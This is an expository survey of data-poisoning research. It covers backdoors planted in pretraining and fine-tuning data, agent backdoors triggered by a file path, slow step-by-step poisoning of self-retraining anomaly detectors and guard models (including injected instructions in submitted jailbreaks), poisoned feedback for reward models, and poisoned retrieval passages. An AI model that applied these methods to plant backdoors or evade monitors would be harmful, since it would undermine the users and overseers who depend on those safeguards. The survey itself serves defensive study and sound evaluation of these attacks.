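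Editors usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that the site publishes twice a month. The snapshot software copies articles in a regular order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor reverts it soon afterward. From past editing records, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. Bans and limits on editing would stop anyone from poisoning nearly that many articles, but an attacker needs far fewer.

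Some of these attacks have become harder. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a file changes at all. The most popular download tool can now check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Checking hashes also discards many harmless images that a website has resized or recompressed. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Carlini and colleagues checked two of the datasets and found no sign that anyone had already used expired domains to poison them.

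Hashes do not help with text that was already malicious when the crawler first saw it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page. The researchers replaced comments in stored copies of pages, rather than on live websites, and ran the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these three rates suggests that planted comments could enter the dataset through 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

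About one in 25 of an attacker's comments would therefore reach the training data. The true rate is probably lower, because the simulation skipped the spam protection that many sites use, and a company with stricter filters would admit fewer comments.

### Whether a larger dataset dilutes the poison

Some argue that scale protects large models, assuming that an attack succeeds only if poison makes up a certain share of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, often about 20 tokens per parameter, so the same share would require more poison. Earlier experiments used a share of 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

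The assumption seems right for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corruption and compared each with a matching clean model. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts unseen text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

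where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. In the simplest theory a is 2. Poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best parameters the error curve is flat, so a small move costs only its square. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues tentatively attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. With any positive exponent, though, diluting the poison reduces the damage.

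Backdoors behave differently. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

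Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then a long run of random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size.

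Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but learned the backdoor about as well. The models also learned it at similar points in training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a backdoor to a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor switches the model's output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, which suggests that the number of steps that contain them matters too.

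Fine-tuning gave similar results with even fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples required changed little when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. The backdoor's success rate exceeded 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar number for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples, or 2%, gave an attack success rate above 90%.

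A larger crawl makes backdoors like these easier to plant, because it offers more places to put the same 250 documents. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, planting 250 documents would take about 6,300 comments. That figure makes the attack look easier than it is, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words of natural English, while each of Souly and colleagues' documents contained hundreds of random tokens, which a filter is more likely to reject. Graf and colleagues also found that gibberish poison disappears if the developer has a language model rewrite web text before training, whereas about two-thirds of false claims survive.

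### Harder behaviours and further training

Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to implant with a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250-document result does not show that so few documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether the result holds for complex behaviours, and whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

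In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested two triggers for a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which can occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

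| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the rates look high, but an agent in daily use might encounter the trigger many times. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they performed as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks. All three models were trained on the same amounts of text and poisoned data, so the increase comes from model size.

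This experiment used much more poison than the gibberish experiment, with a 0.1% share amounting to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored 0.8%, so neither number is precise. Still, the number of documents an attacker needs depends on the behaviour and the trigger. The wording of the poison also matters. Poison worded differently reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger, at the same 0.1% share and the largest model size. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether this more complex backdoor also depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

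The evidence is mixed on whether later clean training removes a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. Similar training nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, switched off the refusal backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, by contrast, the file-path backdoor scored 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

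The content of the clean data may explain the difference. Training to answer German questions in English directly counters speaking German, as preference data about harmful requests does complying with them. Hu and colleagues' clean data never contained the trigger, and their agents almost never issued the malicious command without it, so later training had almost nothing to correct. Unrelated training can also weaken a backdoor, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, it took about 100,000 harmless examples to bring the ASR near zero.

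Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger, and measured how often models preferred that company. With 0.1% poisoned data, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Larger models may therefore lose a planted opinion more easily but retain a hidden trigger better. However, the two studies differ in many other ways, and neither used a model above 4 billion parameters. The largest models in these pretraining experiments, from the 2025 study, had 13 billion parameters, so any figure for a frontier model is an extrapolation.

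### Poison that needs clean data to work

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, adding clean data made little difference to the attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poison that has almost no effect until someone mixes it with clean data.

The researchers' main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. They told one copy, the teacher, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers containing nothing but numbers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. They then trained a second copy, the student, on these examples. In an effect called subliminal learning, a student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher can pick up a trait from the teacher's output even when the output has no visible connection to the trait.

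The student trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The student trained on the combined data answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the prompts that didn't.

Longer training does not explain this. A student model trained on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still gave no German answers, and using twenty times as much poisoned data without clean data raised the rate of German answers to at most 4.0%. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and was zero when all or none of them were.

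The effect also appeared without subliminal learning, as the table shows.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German, after training on number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopts a 19th-century persona, after training on old-fashioned bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
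| Image classifier reads other marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment result is the weakest, since the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The image classifier is a useful check because it is simple. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The classifier labelled patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only after training on 9,000 unpatched images of 0 to 4 with the right labels. Adding 9,000 more unpatched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

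The effect is strongest when the clean data resembles the poison in everything except the trigger and the trait. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the student gave no German answers. Replacing only half of the lists weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. But a close match is not always necessary. In the misalignment experiment, a common set of general instructions raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% with the poison alone to 9.7%.

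### Why contrast helps the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a straight-line formula while keeping its weights small. Suppose each training example has two features. The task, continuing a list of numbers, has size 1, and the trigger has size 0.3 because a name is a small part of the prompt. The trait y is 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. The fitted formula predicts

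y = w₁ × task + w₂ × trigger

and the method picks the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

The penalty, whose strength is λ, stands for the tendency of fine-tuning to stay close to the original model.

When all the training data is poisoned, the task and the trigger always occur together. Any weights with w₁ + 0.3w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly, and the penalty is lowest for the smallest such pair, w₁ = 1/1.09 ≈ 0.92 and w₂ = 0.3/1.09 ≈ 0.28. The trigger contributes 0.3 × 0.28 ≈ 0.08, or 8% of the trait, and the task contributes 92%. An ordinary chat that mentions Michael contains the trigger but no number task, so the trait barely appears.

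A clean example has the task, no trigger and no trait. Enough of them force w₁ towards 0, and the formula can then fit the poisoned examples only if w₂ rises towards 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. Nearly all of the credit moves to the trigger. For p poisoned and n clean examples of the same task, the trigger's contribution is

1 / (1 + c/p + c/(λ + n)), where c = λ/0.3²

The table works this out for 5,000 poisoned examples and λ = 10.

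| Clean examples | Trigger's contribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The formula may also explain why a fixed number of documents was enough in the pretraining experiments. When n is large, the last term vanishes and the contribution becomes 1/(1 + c/p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on the amount of clean data. Web text is full of ordinary documents without the trigger, so pretraining always has contrast. The fine-tuning data for Llama also had contrast, because Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and was refused.

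Without a trigger, the same regression has only the task feature, whose weight is p/(p + n + λ), or roughly the poisoned fraction. The squared error on clean examples is therefore roughly the square of that fraction, as in the simplest theory of general damage. Clean examples counteract the poison here because they have the feature it acts on, but a trigger gives the poison a feature that clean examples lack.

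A two-feature formula only roughly describes a neural network. It implies that no amount of poison could work alone, but 50,000 poisoned number lists taught Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, to answer Michael in German. It also leaves out the training algorithm, but the German backdoor never formed in Gemma when Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method. At very low poisoned shares, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average training step contained less than one poisoned example.

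Measurements inside the German-speaking students fit the explanation better. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had shifted each student's activations in the direction associated with speaking German. After training on poison alone, the shift was small whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. After training on the mixture, it was about six times as large for prompts that mentioned Michael and nearly absent for prompts with other names.

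Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, mostly trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters, and did not test pretraining. If the effect carries over to larger models, a developer could check a purchased dataset by training a trial model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the data with clean examples of the same task.

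## Poisoning a detector that keeps learning from what it watches

A developer can inspect a purchased dataset before training, but a monitoring system that retrains on its own incoming data to keep up with drifting signals often skips that step. Anyone who can send data to the monitor can then add to its next training set, though they usually cannot edit old records. Many monitors learn only from data that raised no alarm. This rule keeps data from sudden attacks out of the training set, but an attacker can still shift what the monitor classifies as normal in small steps.

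### Moving an average step by step

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the mathematics for one of the simplest detectors. It keeps an average, c, of past readings and raises an alarm if a new reading, x, is more than a distance r from c. After each reading it accepts, it updates the average:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

Here n sets how much weight the detector gives to past readings. The attacker's best move is always to submit a reading at the edge of what the detector accepts, x = c + r. That reading raises no alarm and shifts the average by r/n.

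Suppose a monitor tracks how many megabytes a server sends out each hour. The average is 100, r is 20 and n is 10. An intruder wants to copy out data at 200 megabytes an hour, which would set off the alarm today.

| Poisoned reading | Value | Average afterwards | Highest value accepted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 120 | 102 | 122 |
| 2nd | 122 | 104 | 124 |
| 3rd | 124 | 106 | 126 |
| 20th | 158 | 140 | 160 |
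| 40th | 198 | 180 | 200 |

After 40 readings, the monitor accepts 200 without having raised an alarm. Reaching 300 would take 90 readings, because the number needed grows in proportion to the distance to be covered.

The attack is much harder if the monitor weights all past readings equally, because n grows with every reading and each step is smaller than the last. Starting from 10 stored readings, the intruder would need about 560 readings to reach 200 and about 85,000 to reach 300. Kloft and Laskov credit this exponential growth to a 2006 result by Nelson and Joseph. But a monitor that gives old readings full weight also adapts very slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining.

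The intruder in this example controls every reading. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of the readings and the rest stay near 100, the honest readings pull the average back. The two forces balance when

νr = (1 − ν)(c − 100)

so the average settles about rν/(1 − ν) above 100. With 10% of the readings, the intruder can raise it by only about 2 megabytes, however long the attack lasts. With more than half, the shift exceeds 20 and ordinary readings start to raise alarms. A monitor that leaves those readings out of its training then loses its honest counterweight, but a stream of false alarms should also make someone investigate. Kloft and Laskov proved that a limit on either the attacker's share of traffic or the false-alarm rate puts a ceiling on the attacker's progress, and they confirmed their bounds on real web traffic.

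### Spam filters and network traffic

In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the mail its users receive. Their attack used spam filled with ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on these messages, it associated the words with spam and blocked legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. In a more focused version, an attacker who guessed the wording of an expected email could get that email blocked. The poisoned messages were correctly labeled, because they really were spam.

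A year later, Benjamin Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied a detector that learns the usual pattern of traffic across a large network and flags departures from it. An attacker planning to flood part of the network first sends moderate amounts of useless traffic along the same route, so that the retrained detector accepts more variation there. In the slow "boiling frog" version, the attacker adds a little more before each retraining. Poisoning substantially raised the chance that the later flood would escape detection.

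### Spoofed sensors in a water plant

An attacker who spoofs a sensor controls all of its readings, so no honest readings from that sensor correct the detector. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether this is enough to poison a neural network that monitors industrial equipment. The attacker falsifies one sensor, such as a water-level meter, to make the plant's controller act on a badly wrong value and overflow or drain a tank. The detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs recent readings and raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs too much from the readings it received. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains, but only readings that raise no alarm enter the training set.

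The detector was hard to poison. On an artificial wave running from −1 to 1, the attacker could make it accept a false change of at most 0.4, and this took more poisoned samples than there were genuine training samples. Larger changes set off alarms, either on the poison or on clean data. Kravchik and Shabtai then used recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. They could not make the detector accept any of ten recorded sensor attacks at full size. Weakened versions of four attacks got through, but adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of them. The fourth had needed no poison, and halving the alarm threshold stopped it.

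The two researchers and Battista Biggio then got a very different result with data from the same plant in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). They attempted seven of the ten attacks, and all seven succeeded with 1 to 11 poisoned samples against a detector that processed two time steps at once.

Neither paper isolates the reason for the reversal, but the size and location of the attacks probably matter most. In the first study, most of the false values lay far outside the sensor's normal range, and one water level reached 1.8 times its usual maximum. The second study recreated the attacks by altering normal data, and the largest changed a reading by no more than the width of its normal range. Its tests on artificial signals also suggest that location matters. On a wave with a height of 1, the stronger of two poisoning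 methods made the detector accept changes of up to 0.9 at the wave's lowest point, where the false value still looked like a normal value from another time. At the peak, the detector accepted changes of only 0.3 to 0.4, although the network's design ruled out anything above 0.5 there.

The two studies also retrained differently. The first added poison to the existing training set, while the second mixed it with only the most recent part of the old data. The second method is closer to the fixed window in the running-average example, which an attacker can shift more easily.

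The length of the sequences the detector examines affects how many poisoned samples an attack needs. When Kravchik and colleagues lengthened the sequences from 2 time steps to 30, six of the seven attacks still worked, but they needed between 5 and 39 poisoned samples. With longer sequences, a change to one reading affects many overlapping sequences, and the attacker has to keep all of them plausible. The change lowered the detector's overall score only slightly, from about 0.85 to 0.83. On artificial signals, running a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector side by side gave even better protection. One attack needed 8 poisoned samples against the short-sequence detector and 5 against the long-sequence one, but 62 against both together.

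A tighter alarm threshold also helps, because it shortens every step the attacker can take. Kravchik and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2 in most tests, but found that 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on the plant's data. Many of the apparent successes therefore depended on a loose threshold. A long attack could also fail because the plant's normal behaviour drifts and undoes the poison, or because an operator notices. The simulations leave out both risks. The threat is most serious when an attack requires only a familiar-looking value at the wrong time.

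### Guard models that retrain on the attacks they catch

Chatbot developers have a similar reason to keep retraining, because people keep inventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safety rules. The model they retrain is a guard model, a language model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. In a process called Rapid Response, the developer collects jailbreaks that the guard missed, has a second language model write variations on each, and retrains the guard on them. Anthropic has adopted this process for some of its safeguards, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

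Their attacker can only submit jailbreaks, and each one must still work because the developer collects only those that do. The attacker hides an instruction in the submission that takes effect only when the second model reads it. Instead of writing variations of the jailbreak, that model then writes harmless requests chosen by the attacker, which enter the training set labelled unsafe. The attacker thus uses instruction injection to poison the training data.

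The researchers attacked Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2025, and used versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 to write the variations. Each submission produced about three training examples, so 18 submissions could poison about 1% of a 6,000-example training set. One attack made the guard block harmless questions on a chosen subject. Averaged over five subjects, the guard blocked 78% of harmless questions on the targeted subject and 5% on the others. When the target was professional law, it blocked 98% of harmless questions on that subject. Someone could use this attack to make a chatbot useless for one profession or for questions about one company.

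The second attack makes the guard miss harmful requests, even though the attacker can add only examples labeled unsafe. Huang and colleagues took harmless requests that mentioned Harry Potter characters, removed the references, and got the remaining text into the training set as unsafe. The retrained guard then missed 87% of harmful requests that came with a sentence full of the characters' names, compared with 6% for a guard retrained on clean data. According to them, the guard learned to treat Harry Potter references as a sign of safety because they appeared only in safe training text. The poisoned examples never contain the trigger, so searching the training data for suspicious phrases would not find them.

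Screening submissions with another language model caught about 90% of the poisoned ones. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 175 submissions to get 18 through. Replacing Gemini with a model trained to resist injected instructions reduced the share of law questions blocked from 98% to zero. These results are encouraging, but the injected instructions were fixed templates, and an adaptive attack might do better. The backdoor also formed when Huang and colleagues put the altered requests directly into the training set, so resistance to injection would not protect a guard that trains on submissions as they arrive.

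Poisoning with false labels is simpler but requires more access. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small models on 1,100 artificial security alerts, including 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were labeled "benign". Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test set. The poison accounts for only part of this, because cleanly trained versions already dismissed 20% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 71% (Qwen3-4B) of those alerts. In their scenario, a team downloads a poisoned model from a maker who controls the labels. An outsider feeding data to a live monitor would have to trick analysts into supplying the false labels.

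### Judges and public feedback

A judge model scores the answers of other models. A reward model does the same during training, where its scores steer what the trained model learns. Both learn from ratings, some of which come from the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained, without major filtering, on users' "Love" reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. *WorldPM* (2025) trained a preference model on votes from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora.

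The damage depends heavily on whether the attacker can choose the ratings as well as the text. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for a judge built on Mistral-7B. An attacker who could only publish text containing a rare trigger word raised the average score of their own model's answers from 1.3 to 2.3 out of 5, and 1% of the answers got full marks. When this attacker used a writing style as the trigger instead, the average score fell slightly. A malicious annotator, who also assigned the ratings, used the same style to raise the share of answers with full marks from 14% to 85%. The paper's claim that poisoning 1% of the data can triple a score assumes an attacker who also picks which examples to poison. Tong and colleagues also poisoned a small guard model, which raised the share of toxic prompts it let through from 45% to 83%.

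Ordinary users fall between these cases, since they can vote on a chatbot's answers but cannot write them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this limit by asking the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, and upvoting the false one whenever it appeared. They simulated this by training Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023, on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them poisoned. On multiple-choice questions about invented animals, the model chose the false answer 65% of the time, up from 5%.

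For false financial news, the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. This fits the earlier finding that a near-constant number of documents can plant a backdoor. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does little to counteract the poisoned votes because that feedback concerns other subjects. In the running average, by contrast, every honest reading directly counteracts the false ones.

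When the model had to answer in its own words, it repeated the false facts in only 16% of answers about them, even with half of 10,000 pieces of feedback poisoned. Insecure programming habits transferred better and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions. The effect on multiple-choice questions shrank to about 11% under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main result, but that seems to overstate the similarity.

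Other evidence on preference data is just as uneven. *GREAT* (2025) cites earlier studies in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough to steer a model, and *SAFER* (2025) cites one in which 0.5% planted a backdoor through DPO. But in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), attacks that poisoned 10% of the pairs succeeded only 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) offers a plausible reason such attacks are hard to control: each piece of feedback is only a choice between answers, and it affects what the model later writes only indirectly.

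### Delays, fixed references and caps

Retraining less often does not by itself make poisoning harder. Suppose the traffic monitor collects ten readings, replaces its average with theirs, and keeps the alarm limits fixed in between. The intruder can send ten readings of 120, then ten each of 140, 160 and 180, and again reach the goal after 40. A delay helps only if someone uses the time, for example to compare a meter with a second instrument or to remove data from an account later found to be malicious. It also leaves the monitor out of date for longer, which for a guard model means more days on which a new jailbreak works. Huang and colleagues argue that such systems cannot combine fast adaptation, good performance on ordinary requests and resistance to poisoning.

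Fixed reference data gives the operator a baseline the attacker cannot move. If the traffic monitor's average must stay within 30 of the original 100, no reading above 150 will pass, however patient the intruder is. The operator can also keep a list of known attacks and reject any update that stops the detector from catching them. Nelson and colleagues proposed a related defence for spam filters, which measures how each new message changes the filter's accuracy on trusted mail and discards the harmful ones. A slow attack might still pass, because each step does little damage. The reference data also needs occasional renewal. Kravchik and colleagues cite data from one test plant where normal drift made a detector trained on old readings useless.

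Reference tests are much weaker against backdoors, because they rarely contain the trigger. Huang and colleagues trained their poisoned guards until the guards scored at least 90% on held-out jailbreaks of each type, so they would have passed a routine check. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested ways of recovering unknown triggers from about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Ranking candidate strings by how well they set off the bad behaviour found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but this can work only if the trigger is among the candidates. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger from the model's gradients never found it.

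Limits on each source's influence have the clearest mathematical support, since an attacker with 10% of the readings can barely move the running average. For feedback on language models, a limit on the number of examples makes more sense than a limit on their share, because 100 votes had a large effect even at 1% of the total. Either kind of limit requires the operator to know which contributions come from the same person, since an attacker with 18 accounts could send one poisoned jailbreak from each.

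Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend looking for traces of this coordination, such as votes at regular intervals, a sudden surge of top ratings from one region, or one customer who supplies most of the failure reports about a tool. Their examples are hypothetical, and a careful attacker could vary the timing. A developer can also limit the overall influence of public feedback. The system trained on "Love" reactions partly did this by combining the reward model based on those reactions with two others, one for helpfulness, trained on expert annotations, and one for safety.

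## Poisoned documents, logs and memories at the moment of decision

False text in the documents, logs or memories that a trained system consults can affect its next answer, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it.

### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

In a system that uses retrieval, the model sees only the few stored passages that best match the question. A poisoned passage therefore has to meet two conditions: it must be among the selected passages, and it must change the answer once the model reads it. The attack success rate is the product of the two chances:

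ASR = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieval)

The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank first but give the model no false answer to repeat, while a plain statement of the false answer might rank too low for the model to see it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) met both conditions by joining two pieces of text. The first resembles the question, and an attacker who knows nothing about the retrieval software can use the question itself. The second gives the false answer, worded so that a model shown only this piece would repeat it.

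With five such passages per question, the attack produced the chosen false answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people had typed into Google. The attacker could not see the store, which held 2,681,468 genuine passages, and could not query the model or the retrieval software. Five passages are about 0.0002% of that store, but if they rank highest for a question, they can fill a list of five results no matter how many irrelevant passages rank below them. Each set of five corrupts only one answer, so an attacker who wanted to corrupt a thousand unrelated answers would need about 5,000 passages.

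### A single poisoned document

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that planting five passages makes the attack too easy. For most of the 50 questions the researchers checked from the same set, fewer than three of the top five genuine passages supported the right answer, so five planted passages would easily outnumber the ones that did. A real attacker may not manage to plant that many, and a cluster of similar passages is easier to notice.

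Zhang and colleagues' attack plants one passage per question. The passage repeats the question, mentions the right answer but dismisses it as outdated, and says that newer data support the false answer. It doesn't have to outnumber the accurate passages because it gives the model a reason to discount them. In a second version, a language model rewrites these parts as coherent prose, which can also corrupt the answers to related questions. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded more often than four earlier ones on three datasets, and that four defences failed to stop it. The attacker has to know the right answer in advance, which is easy for public facts but may be hard for facts in a company's internal documents.

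Planted passages that falsely claim to be up to date are hard to defend against because new documents often do replace old ones. A system that ignored all claims to be up to date would give outdated answers. Recording when each passage entered the store would not help much, since the planted passage really is newer.

Zou and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, so their 97% is a poor guide to current systems. The SearchGEO tests, which placed the attacker's pages at the top of the search results, showed that newer models differ widely on the second condition. AI research systems reached the false conclusion in roughly 60% of the runs that retrieved the fabricated dataset.

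### Documents that contain no commands

Much of the work on hostile documents concerns instruction injection. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) uses the term "attack by content" for documents that contain no command but mislead a model with false or one-sided information. In one of its examples, an agent is looking for a cheap flight. A travel site could inject an instruction telling the agent to ignore its competitors. The site could also carry out an attack by content by promising to refund 90% of the price after three days, with no intention of paying.

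A detector of hidden commands finds nothing in the second page because it contains no command. An honest travel site and a dishonest one could publish the refund offer in identical words, so even a better detector would have to classify both pages the same way if it examined only the text. Telling them apart requires information from outside the page, such as whether earlier customers received their refunds.

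Some people already write this kind of page for software to read. Schlichtkrull cites reports of fake eBay listings for a scarce graphics card. The sellers warned people in the description not to buy, because they were trying to catch the automated buyers that resellers use.

To measure this weakness, Schlichtkrull used a language model to help write 60 fictional scenarios about charity, finance, health care, law, politics and worthless products. In each, a model working as a research agent had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. The 19 models tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025, each included between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. They did worst on fake charities, where 18 of the 19 models included every document.

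### Fact-checking as a defence

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents use the methods of automated fact-checking. The agent would choose which claims are worth checking, then search for evidence, investigate the source, decide whether to accept the claim, and explain the decision to the user. To estimate the benefit, Schlichtkrull gave the models a sentence refuting each document, a warning about its source, or both. The table shows the share of misleading documents that five of the models passed on.

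| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

When given both the source warning and the refutation, every model except Command R+ passed on 10% or less. The source warning worked better than the refutation on all 19 models, even though the paper argues for fact-checking. Much of the benefit therefore depends on knowing who the source is, and an attacker who borrows a reputable name would avoid the warning.

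The experiment shows that models use good evidence when given it, but not that an automated system could find that evidence. Schlichtkrull wrote every refutation and warning for its scenario, and all of them were correct. In a 2024 result the paper cites, the best automated systems judged only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly, though newer systems may do better. The test also contained no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score.

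A checker's errors on true documents matter because most documents are true. Suppose an agent reads 2,000 documents, 100 of them false, and the checker correctly classifies 65% of the true ones and 65% of the false ones. It flags 65 false documents and 665 true ones, so 91% of its warnings are wrong. An agent that rejected every flagged document would lose about a third of the true ones and still accept 35 false ones.

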